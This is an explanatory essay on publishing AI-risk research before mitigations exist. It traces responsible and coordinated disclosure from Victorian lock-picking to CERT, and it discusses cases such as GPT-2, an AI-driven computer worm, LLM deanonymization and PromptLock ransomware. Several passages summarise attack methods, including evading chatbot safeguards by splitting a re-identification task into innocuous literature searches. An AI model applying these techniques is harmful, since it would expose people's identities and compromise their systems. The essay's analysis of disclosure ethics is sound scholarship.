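# Publishing research on AI risks before there is a fix: the public-interest case and the norms of responsible disclosure

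## What does it mean to publish a risk before there is a fix?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence sometimes find a way for it to cause harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and they have to decide whether to describe it publicly. Computer security researchers have argued over the same decision for decades. Many of them have settled on coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure in older usage, which means first privately telling whoever can repair the problem and telling everyone else later. This works when somebody can repair the problem, but with AI it is often unclear whether anybody can.

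Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to publish *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They had built a working prototype of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and run it inside a sealed test network. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop it by repairing the weaknesses it relies on. The prototype used an AI model to work out its attacks as it went, so no single repair would stop it, and defences still needed research. The researchers thought their paper would help society prepare but could also help someone build a worm for use in real attacks. Before publishing, they asked their university for guidance, told several Canadian government bodies, cut details from the manuscript and restricted the code to their own team while the university worked on a procedure for vetting outside researchers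 who might request it.

### The choices open to a finder

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the working code or procedure for doing so. A mitigation is anything that prevents or reduces the harm, such as a software patch, a safeguard in an AI model, a law or a change of habit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the people able to fix it, or one that attackers use before a fix exists.

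The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the oldest organisation that mediates between people who find software vulnerabilities and the vendors, the companies that make the software and have to repair it. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists what a finder can do. Under no disclosure, the finder keeps everything private, sometimes because a contract requires it. Under limited disclosure, the finder announces that a problem exists but withholds the technical details or the demonstration code, to slow attackers down until a fix is in place. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, typically giving the vendor less than a day's warning or none.

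In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports a flaw privately to the vendor and proposes a publication date. The two then try to publish together once a patch is ready, but if the vendor never answers, the finder may publish on the proposed date anyway. The period between the private report and publication is called the disclosure window, or embargo.

These choices can be combined more freely than the labels suggest. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide for practitioners, attributes most disputes to timing, the amount of detail and the audience, and a finder can decide each of those separately. Guan and colleagues gave the public a limited account, warned the government privately, and planned fuller access for vetted researchers.

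### A bug, a flaw in a model, a threat to society

A finding about AI may concern an ordinary software bug, a flaw in an AI model or product, or a threat to society that AI makes possible. Arguments that are sound for one of these can fail badly for another, because the three differ in who would have to fix the problem, how long that would take, and how likely a complete fix is.

When software has a bug, someone is usually in a position to fix it. If a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's conversations, the company that runs the site can correct the code. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared disclosure across several scientific fields and found that software flaws are unusually easy to fix. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and automatic updates deliver it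 to users. On a website, the repair takes effect for everyone at once. Fixes can miss some users, though, when other vendors have built the faulty component into their own products or when customers never install updates.

Flaws in AI models are a wider category. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without anyone acting maliciously and before any harm has happened. The best-known example is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer tried to prevent.

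The developer is the obvious one to fix a jailbreak, by training the model further or adding a filter. But the behaviour comes from training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, and a filter that catches one wording may miss another. A partial fix can be quick, but fixing the problem completely may require research that nobody has done yet.

Longpre and colleagues also point to flaws that affect many companies' models at once. The companies do not by default pass reports on to each other, so the finder has to use a separate reporting channel for each. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, which calls for new safeguards from several parties; its authors told model developers before publishing. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download,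 a repaired version does not fix the copies people already have.

When the threat is to society, it is hard to say who the vendor would be. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, a useful and very old habit that no company maintains. Firms can tell their staff to call back before moving money, but each has to do so separately. Software that detects synthetic speech might exist and still be impractical, because somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Some mitigation is usually possible in such cases, but it tends to be slow, uneven and incomplete.

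Mass re-identification is a similar case. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent with web search to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. As the researchers acknowledge, people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying very hard to stay anonymous, so the success rate against careful users is probably lower. The low price is more worrying than the success rate, because a skilled investigator could always have identified one person this way, but the labour involved protected everyone else.

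Forums could restrict access to old posts, and AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but neither step would remove copies that others have already made. Lermen and colleagues note that for older, structured datasets, the only mitigation that generally worked was not releasing the data. A forum could not follow that advice without shutting down. They ask instead for a rethinking of privacy expectations, platform policies and social norms, which is reasonable, but they don't specify who should do this or by when.

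Sometimes part of the problem does have an owner who can be notified. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes re-identifying scientists in interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published, so its author could write to Anthropic, and did so within a day of the transcripts' release. Withdrawing that dataset would help the people in it, but would not stop the technique from being used on other datasets.

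Automated propaganda can also be a risk that a vendor can fix only in part. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines how posts on public platforms can steer what AI search engines cite, a service that commercial providers already support. A search company could treat its share of the problem as a product flaw and change how it picks sources, but the trade in accounts and posts would remain. The adaptive worm is similar. Each weakness it uses has a vendor who could patch it, but nobody can patch the general ability of AI models to find the next one.

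### From picked locks to a 45-day rule

People argued over publishing security flaws before computers existed. During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs declared that every lock made in England up to then was easy to pick. He opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes in front of eleven witnesses, then locked it again in seven. He then spent 51 hours over sixteen days opening a padlock that the firm of Bramah kept in its shop window with an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could open it.

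Hobbs and Dodd (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, explained lock-picking with diagrams and addressed doubts at the time about whether it should be discussed openly. They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. They argued that ignorance would harm honest owners. They compared the case to press reports on adulterated milk, which informed customers about a practice the milkmen already knew. Hobbs had brought out his own locks by then, so he was not a neutral party.

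Others were less grateful to Hobbs. According to a passage in Price's *A Treatise on Fire & Thief-Proof Depositories and Locks and Keys*, he had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". The same passage says that the method had already been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years but that, fortunately for the owners of strong boxes, very few people had noticed it. The two sides' moral argument rested on a factual disagreement about how much burglars already knew, and neither side offered a way to measure it.

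The exposure led to a better lock, but locks already on people's doors stayed as they were. Chubb added teeth and notches that defeated the published technique, although Hobbs and Dodd believed that a skilled operator could still make a false key by feel. Much the same happened in 2003, when Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Shevlane and Dafoe report that locksmiths called this irresponsible. Blaze himself said the only fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, building by building.

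Software acquired a standing institution for these problems in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread through defence and research computers. *Communications of the ACM* traces the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to a confidential memo in which Scherlis and Squires, who were both involved in the response, urged the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, to set up a team on duty around the clock. CERT began at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. Announcing it publicly a month later, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with so many different systems. The new Coordination Center would therefore bring together technical experts, site managers and industry contacts, and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, but DARPA did not mention publishing them.

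By the early 1990s this reticence had begun to irritate system administrators. One complaint in a post by Corey (1994) to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded the year before for open discussion of vulnerabilities, was that CERT's notices named the affected product and the vendors who had patches but didn't describe the vulnerability. Anyone running another version of the same code could not tell whether they were at risk. An exchange in a post by Simmons (1994) records the hope that the list would cut the time between discovery and widespread repair "from years to months".

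The Bugtraq mailing list became the home of full disclosure, but not all its readers supported it unconditionally. Hartman (1994) polled them and received 25 usable answers. Seven respondents wanted full disclosure on a timed or staged schedule, and two opposed it altogether. Rauch, whose company ran the list by 1999, wrote in *Full Disclosure* (1999) that it always encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting. He argued against secrecy on the grounds that the honest finder is often not the first, and that attackers may have had the same exploit for months.

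The compromise came from CERT/CC, which had been on the cautious side. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks could bring the date forward, and a problem that required changing an established technical standard could push it back. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code, and quoted Hernan on the public's interest in knowing the risk and the vendors' interest in having enough time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days, although other organisations now set different deadlines.

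Two years later, Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to turn the compromise into a written procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The vendor was to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to resolve the problem within thirty. It could then ask the finder to hold back the details for up to thirty more days to give customers time to install the fix. The finder was to grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder was to work with a coordinator such as CERT/CC to announce the vulnerability.

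### Why "coordinated" replaced "responsible"

Christey and Wysopal used "responsible" to mean recognizing a formal, repeatable process for handling reports, but few people understood it that way. According to CERT/CC, vendors say it is irresponsible to publish without a patch, finders reply that slow patching is irresponsible, and the word doesn't help settle the dispute because each side defines it by its own values.

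Wysopal himself came to agree. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) quotes him calling the term "too loaded" and proposing "coordinated disclosure" instead. Microsoft adopted the new name that July. In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, independent researcher Dino Dai Zovi said the old name had implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible.

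Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) described the new approach as no huge departure from responsible disclosure. It set no fixed deadline and accepted publication of details before a patch only when attacks were already under way. CERT/CC also uses the word "coordinated", but it publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. People who favour coordinated disclosure can therefore still disagree about whether a finder may ever publish over a vendor's objection.

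The older word, "responsible", resurfaced in AI in 2019, when OpenAI called its delayed release of the language model GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". That year, Crootof observed in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that there was no agreement about what AI researchers owed the public when they published. "Coordinated" disclosure can be difficult in AI because it requires someone to coordinate with. Someone who finds a jailbreak can write to the model's developer, but Guan and colleagues had no vendor to write to about adaptive worms in general. They went to the Canadian government instead, and used their paper to invite other governments to get in touch.

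## Why publish a threat that nobody can yet stop?

Guan and colleagues briefed the Canadian government on adaptive worms, and they also published their work because they thought society needed to prepare. Researchers who make this choice usually appeal to the public interest, which can mean at least six separate claims. Each claim depends on different facts, and some would justify publishing far less of the research than others would.

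### Six claims and what they depend on

The oldest argument for publishing is that attackers will find the method anyway, if they don't have it already. Hobbs and Dodd said this about burglars. It has some force in AI, since other people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But the argument holds only if the people who rediscover a method include some who would do harm, and if they find it so soon that withholding it would have given defenders little extra time. Even then, it shows only that publishing does little damage, so the case for publishing needs another argument to show a benefit.

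The case for publishing usually rests on the claim that defenders cannot prepare for something they have never heard of. This assumes that they can act on the warning. A bank that learns how convincing cloned voices have become can stop accepting instructions by telephone, but a web forum has few good options when it learns how cheaply an AI agent can identify its users. Defenders also vary a lot in how much detail they need. The bank doesn't need a recipe for cloning voices, but someone building a detector might need the cloning tool itself.

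A related claim is that publication recruits people to work on mitigations. A private briefing reaches only the experts the finder can think of, while a paper may reach someone better suited to the problem. This requires that people the finder doesn't know have useful skills and that the problem attracts them. Brundage and colleagues thought academic incentives were good at drawing people to the hardest research problems. They expected defences to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits existing incentives. Persuading thousands of firms to verify payment requests by calling back before they transfer money is a different sort of work, and a paper seems unlikely to recruit many people to do it.

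Publication can also put pressure on a firm that would otherwise delay a fix. Economists have measured this effect on software vendors' patching. The pressure works only if the firm can fix the problem and cares what its customers or regulators think. If no firm is responsible for the problem, this is not a reason to publish.

Another argument for publishing is that lawmakers need evidence of a harm before it occurs if they are to prevent it. This argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that lawmakers act on studies as well as on disasters, and that the studies are good enough to base a law on.

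Finally, people exposed to a risk may have a moral right to know about it, even if knowing does them little practical good. The case for this right is strongest when they accepted the risk because of a false assurance. But it supports telling them that the danger exists and how bad it is, which a finder can do without explaining how to carry out the attack. The same is mostly true of informing lawmakers. Only people building or testing a technical mitigation regularly need the method.

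### GPT-2, Grover and the replication

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions. Both sides of the public dispute that followed drew on the arguments above. OpenAI had described the model openly, so the dispute was more about releasing a tool than about describing a threat.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. They feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. The intervals gave its researchers time to study each version and its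 effects before releasing the next. They were also meant to give other researchers time to work on mitigations, and the public time to learn "to mistrust everything they read a little more".

OpenAI signed agreements with outside researchers to study GPT-2's risks and look for defences. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's output. Solaiman and colleagues report that such agreements took extensive negotiation. The arrangement kept the model out of general circulation but let OpenAI choose who could look for defences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral third party make that choice, partly so that auditors would not fear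 losing access if they reported unflattering findings.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a generator of false news, to study how to detect such articles. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news outlet, Grover writes an article to match. People rated Grover's rewritten versions of propaganda as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, with averages of 2.42 and 2.19 on a three-point scale.

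The researchers then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 Grover articles as examples. Grover, used as a detector, got 92% right, and the best other model got 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was critical, because if they stayed private "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks". They added that attackers would not have to wait for a release, since collecting the data cost about $10,000 and training the largest version about $25,000. They gave the model to researchers first.

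Their experiment supports the claim about preparation fairly well. A detector trained on only a few of the attacker's articles (between 16 and 256) did no better than guessing. Also training it on articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%, so access to a similar generator helped defenders a great deal. A detector based on Grover also identified news articles by another model, the largest GPT-2, with 96% accuracy.

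The detector's 92% accuracy is less impressive as a practical defence, because half the test articles were machine-written, a higher share than in a 2019 newsfeed. Suppose only ten articles in a thousand were machine-written, and the detector misjudged 8% of both machine-written and genuine articles. It would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 79 genuine articles. Zellers and colleagues saw this danger and wanted human moderators to stay involved.

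The most direct criticism of OpenAI's policy came from Brown University in August, after the third stage of the release. In *OpenGPT-2*, whose full title includes the words "You Can Too", Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues argued that delay works as a security strategy only if the model is hard to replicate. Gokaslan and Cohen, the two students who led the work, had trained their own version at the full 1.5 billion parameters and put its weights online while OpenAI was still withholding the original weights.

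The students' replication showed that capable people outside a leading laboratory could copy GPT-2 within months, but not that a spammer could. By publishing the weights, the students removed any remaining difficulty, so their demonstration helped make its own conclusion true. Someone who can replicate a model can still decide not to release it. Solaiman and colleagues report that Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

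OpenAI conceded much of the point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, motivated actors could replicate the rest, so "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. They also admitted that before the announcement they hadn't known whether or how quickly other laboratories would build something similar, and that afterwards they were largely unable to learn how replication efforts were going. This is a general weakness of the claim that others will find it anyway, because the claim depends on what other people are working on, and the person deciding whether to publish usually cannot see that.

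The widespread misuse of GPT-2 that had been feared did not happen in 2019. OpenAI monitored forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements, and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, and judged that the people involved lacked the skill and resources to carry out their ideas. They cautioned that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

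The visible record suggests that there was little harm for the delay to prevent, because the Brown model was available for the last part of the period and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. That evidence covers only a couple of months, and only attackers who talked in public, so the delay may still have prevented some harm.

The falling cost of training would soon have ended any delay gained by withholding GPT-2. By May 2024, anyone could rent a server and train the smallest version from scratch for $20, according to Willison (2024) in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. A staged release can also fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

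### Six scientists in a public dataset

In January 2026, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* applied the same reasoning to a re-identification technique, in a case where the company did not do what the finder asked. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic had released transcripts, with some details redacted, of 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. For the paper, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tested whether AI tools could identify the 125 scientists among them.

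A language model picked out the 24 transcripts in which a scientist discussed published work. An AI agent with web search then looked for matching publications, rated its confidence in each match and gave reasons for and against it. Li repeated the search until no new match received the top rating. By then, seven transcripts had a top-rated match. Li compared them with the publications and accepted six. The seventh scientist's paper was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier work by much the same group.

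Matching an interviewee to a jointly written paper leaves a handful of possible people, but some of the six matches were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Typing requests into ordinary chat products worked about as well. Their safeguards did not prevent this, because Li could split the job into tasks that looked like harmless literature searches.

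Six out of 125 is just under 5%, and Li made the matches by reading, without confirming them with the participants. The share may grow as more of the scientists' papers appear. Being identified could be unpleasant for those affected. Some had admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills or had criticised their collaborators, and others had described uses of AI that might break an institution's or a journal's rules.

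Li gave two main reasons for publishing. First, publishing added little risk, because the tools were widely available and the attack required no special skill, so motivated attackers could plausibly discover it and might already have done so. Second, open reporting would let others recognise the threat, measure it under controlled conditions and develop mitigations. Li withheld the participants' identities, the code, the detailed prompts and the specifics of how to scale up the attack or bypass safeguards.

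Li had contacted Anthropic on 5 December, sharing the method, the results and a few examples to check. He asked it to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to inform the participants and seek their consent again. The team responsible for the dataset and Anthropic's privacy team replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that Anthropic had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. The teams called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts, but as of 8 January it had done nothing more.

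The arguments for publishing are mixed. Attackers would plausibly find the method anyway at fifty cents a try, though Li offered no evidence that any had. The low cost also means that an attacker needs little more than news of the result, so withholding the prompts protects the participants less than it would if the technique were difficult. Pressure on the vendor led to only one clarification, which came from private correspondence before the paper appeared.

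The argument that participants had a right to know is stronger. In its script for general-workforce interviews, Anthropic promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". The scientists were a different group, but Li thought participants could reasonably believe that the release was anonymous. Li had identified only a few of them and so could not warn them all directly, and Anthropic had declined to contact them again.

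Publication may have been most useful to everyone else who releases interview data. They had no shared contact address, and any of them could have been about to make the same mistake.

### Threats with no vendor and no date

Private notice is even harder when a threat is some years away. The mitigation may be a law, a technical standard or new infrastructure, such as a way to prove that a video is authentic. Each of these takes years, so CERT/CC's 45 days are not a useful guide. No small group could do the work in confidence either, because a parliament can hardly debate a law against a danger that nobody may name in public.

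Brundage and colleagues wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for this situation. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and considered attacks that were already possible or plausible within five years. The 26 authors wanted people to prevent the harms without delaying AI's benefits. They illustrated the threats with short invented stories, which show what could go wrong without giving anyone a working tool. In one, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins a ministry's own robots, works alongside them and seeks out the finance minister. In another, an AI system works out that a security administrator loves model trains, and an attacker sends her an infected brochure.

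Brundage and colleagues also recognised that not everyone would be equally protected. Governments and large companies can buy defences as they become available. Small firms, poorer states and individuals depend on defences built into the products they already use, which may require regulation or a non-profit organisation willing to give the defences away. Those who could secure a system may have little incentive to do so, because the data that leaks usually belongs to other people. They also expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from attack.

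Some of their forecasts came true before adequate defences existed. They warned that criminals might use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and in 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe discussed a real fraud of that kind. They also warned of "an epidemic of intelligent computer viruses". Eight years later, defences against the worm that Guan and colleagues built still needed research. Nobody knows how much worse things would be without the 2018 warning, but evidently defenders can know about a threat for years and remain unprepared.

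Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, and suggested studying the use of pre-publication risk assessments in areas of special concern. They added that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy whose real motive is commercial.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

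Publishing a threat before anyone has used it is one way to ease the dilemma, because the evidence is then available before the damage occurs. Outside researchers are especially important here because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media or software vulnerabilities, but the early evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modelling, theory and controlled laboratory studies. Such work can show that an attack is possible, but it is much less informative about how often people will attempt it or how much damage they will do. A legislator needs to know both to decide whether a law is justified.

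Jack Clark helped write both the 2018 report and OpenAI's account of GPT-2. Five years after GPT-2, he was worried about using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but now cautioned that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up a power once they have it.

His objection applies more to laws than to publication. Companies can act on early evidence and change course later. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A published warning can prompt reversible steps like these even when the evidence is too weak to justify a law.

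### A warning about mirror bacteria

Biology has a precedent for publishing very early. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but all known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, though some scientists had taken early steps towards making one, out of curiosity and in the hope of medical uses.

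In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concluded that these bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most had at first doubted the danger, and some had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working on a mirror cell but "changed track", Common Dreams reported.

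Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places, but Adamala and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone could deploy them widely enough to stop a mirror organism from spreading. The only adequate safeguard was never to create one. They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, that governments consider monitoring sales of certain mirror-image components, and that research on mirror molecules for drugs continue without new restrictions.

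In its longer technical report, the group reasons that making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, so a malicious reader could do little with the warning in the near term. But well-meaning scientists would probably make them eventually if nobody raised the alarm. Publication could therefore stop the people most likely to cause the harm, while telling others little they could use. This is almost the opposite of arguing that attackers will find the threat anyway. The group also said explicitly that publicity isn't always the best response to a threat.

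Few threats from AI fit that description. Re-identifying a scientist takes four minutes, and someone with bad motives doesn't need a large laboratory's cooperation to do it. The precedent applies better to warnings about AI systems that nobody can build yet, when building them would take a lot of money and many skilled people, who might read the warning and reconsider.

Even under such favourable conditions, policy has come slowly. Two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, gave the same range in November 2026. The guide introduces the subject to policymakers and advisers who may be new to it, and describes the policy discussion as still emerging, nearly two years after the warning.

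## How can describing a threat do harm?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could publish early partly because a malicious reader would have needed years and a huge budget to act on the warning. Someone who reads about a threat from AI may be able to act on it the same day. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", and sorted such hazards into types. He aimed only to catalogue these harms and did not say how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so his list can help a researcher notice a danger but can't settle whether to publish.

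### Recipes, ideas and attention

A data hazard comes from specific information that someone can use directly. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. In AI, it might be the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works, or the code of an adaptive worm. Leaving out details reduces this hazard because attackers have to work them out themselves. This protection weakens as AI models get better at filling in missing steps.

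An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. Bostrom notes that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and that showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. In AI, anyone who hears that a chatbot with web search can identify people in anonymous interviews can start experimenting. Withholding such an idea is the only way to keep it from spreading, and that stops working once someone else who has had the idea publishes it.

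An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the most effective ones saves an attacker from having to search for them. A survey that ranks known attacks on AI agents by how often they succeed might contain nothing new and still be useful to a criminal. Omitting technical details barely reduces this risk. Omitting the success rates and costs would reduce it more, but defenders need those figures to decide what to fix first. Bostrom also noted that the better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

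Saying that the information was already public is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds. The lock-picking method Hobbs used had long been in print, but hardly anyone had noticed it until he made it famous.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of attention doing harm. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons were useful, and began developing its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a warning can lead someone to pursue a weapon even if it contains no technical details.

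Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn especially against late suppression, because a public row over whether to release a finding draws attention to it, and attackers can learn from the row which methods experts fear. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing the work, but by then the central idea was public. Lewis and colleagues would prefer researchers to consider such hazards before they begin an experiment.

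### Why the likely attacker matters

Lewis and colleagues consider who is likely to misuse the information, because some people could do more harm with it than others. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any method that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily discovered method is risky, because many of them would never have thought of it.

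The old argument that attackers will find the method anyway is truer of some attackers than others. An intelligence service would probably have worked out on its own that AI can re-identify people from their writing. Someone looking for a former partner who has moved away might not have, and such people far outnumber intelligence services.

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Information is most hazardous when it supplies the hardest missing piece or replaces something else the attacker lacks, such as money or skill. In many attacks with AI, the model supplies the skill. An unskilled reader may then need to know little more than that the model can carry out the attack, which a paper's title can convey. The hazard can also grow after publication if the remaining pieces become easier to obtain.

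One publication can create both serious risks and benefits. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another laboratory might otherwise make the same mistake with a more dangerous virus. Critics thought the paper should not have been published, while some experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

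Lewis and colleagues leave that dispute open but argue that the case for disclosure has to be stronger when the worst outcome threatens civilisation. They also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. That seems right for smallpox. For most AI findings, the worst case is much less severe, and uncertainty is so common that the same rule could block the publication of nearly all of them.

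### PromptLock

In August 2025, the Slovak antivirus company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where people upload suspicious files to scan them with many antivirus products, and where security companies look for new threats.

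ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock used in attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET knew nothing about the code's origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it. The uploader turned out to be a team at New York University. The researchers contacted ESET, which added a correction to its announcement on 3 September.

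*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ransomware prototype that carried instructions in plain English instead of the prewritten attack code that ordinary ransomware contains. An AI model followed those instructions to write the code on the victim's machine, pick out the valuable files and compose a ransom note that referred to them. The researchers tested the prototype with models that anyone can download, in isolated environments that stood in for a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller.

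The model could carry out the attack without human help, from surveying the machine to writing the ransom note, although it refused some requests. It never wrote the same code twice, which makes it harder for security software to recognise the attack from earlier examples. It also touched only selected files, so it did not cause the bursts of disk activity that often reveal ransomware. One complete run would have cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. Raz and colleagues concluded that criminals could profitably attack victims previously too small to be worth the effort. They suggested that defenders watch who opens sensitive files, plant decoy files and control which AI services a company's machines can contact.

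The experiment started with the prototype already on the machine. The researchers did not have it break in, spread to other machines, gain extra privileges or use advanced methods to hide. The experiment was good evidence that a model could run the middle of a ransomware attack, but left open whether it could get past a competent company's defences.

The mistake was in how the team handled the program. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that the team uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET found it without knowing where it came from. The paper nevertheless states that the team released "no usable ransomware samples". Perhaps the researchers did not regard a laboratory prototype as usable. But VirusTotal shares uploads with security companies and lets paying customers download them, so the team no longer controlled who could study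 the program. ESET listed digital fingerprints for seven Windows and Linux samples. A clear label inside the program, or a message to the main antivirus companies beforehand, would probably have prevented the confusion.

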